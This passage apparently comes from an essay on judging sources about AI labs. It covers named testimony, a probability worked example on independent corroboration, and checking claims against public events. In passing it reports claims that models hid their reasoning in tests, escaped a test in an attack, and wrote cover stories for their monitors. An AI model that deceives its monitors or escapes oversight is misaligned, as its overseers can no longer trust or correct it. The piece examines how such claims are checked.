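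Palisade Research, a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour to policymakers and the public, has also gathered testimony from named people. Named testimony is easier to scrutinise than an article based on unnamed sources, but no more representative. People who speak openly have usually already left their jobs, can afford to lose them, or work for an employer that tolerates criticism. They also face social pressures that anonymity removes, although unnamed sources may be less careful about accuracy.

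### What corroboration can settle

Reporters guard against this carelessness by looking for other people who can confirm a claim. Suppose a reporter thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model hid its reasoning in a test. She judges that an employee would say so 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent if it were false. One source raises the probability to 80 percent, a second independent source raises it to 94 percent, and a third to 98 percent. But if the second and third only heard about it from the first, the probability stays at 80 percent. In companies where news travels through group chats, two dozen sources may have far fewer separate pieces of evidence.

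Public events can also corroborate a claim. Mills's sources described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones. She noted that an Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped prove hundreds of mathematical results. The Hugging Face attack showed that such models could escape a test. Outsiders have a harder time checking whether the models also write cover stories for their monitors, because that requires the test records. An evaluator with access could examine those records, and a whistleblower could tell a regulator which records to request.

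The claim that a model is too dangerous to release is different because it depends on a prediction. More sources can show that more people sincerely believe it, but those people may all be relying on the same test results and the same assumptions about what safety research will achieve. Even Mills's sources disagreed about whether a fix was possible.
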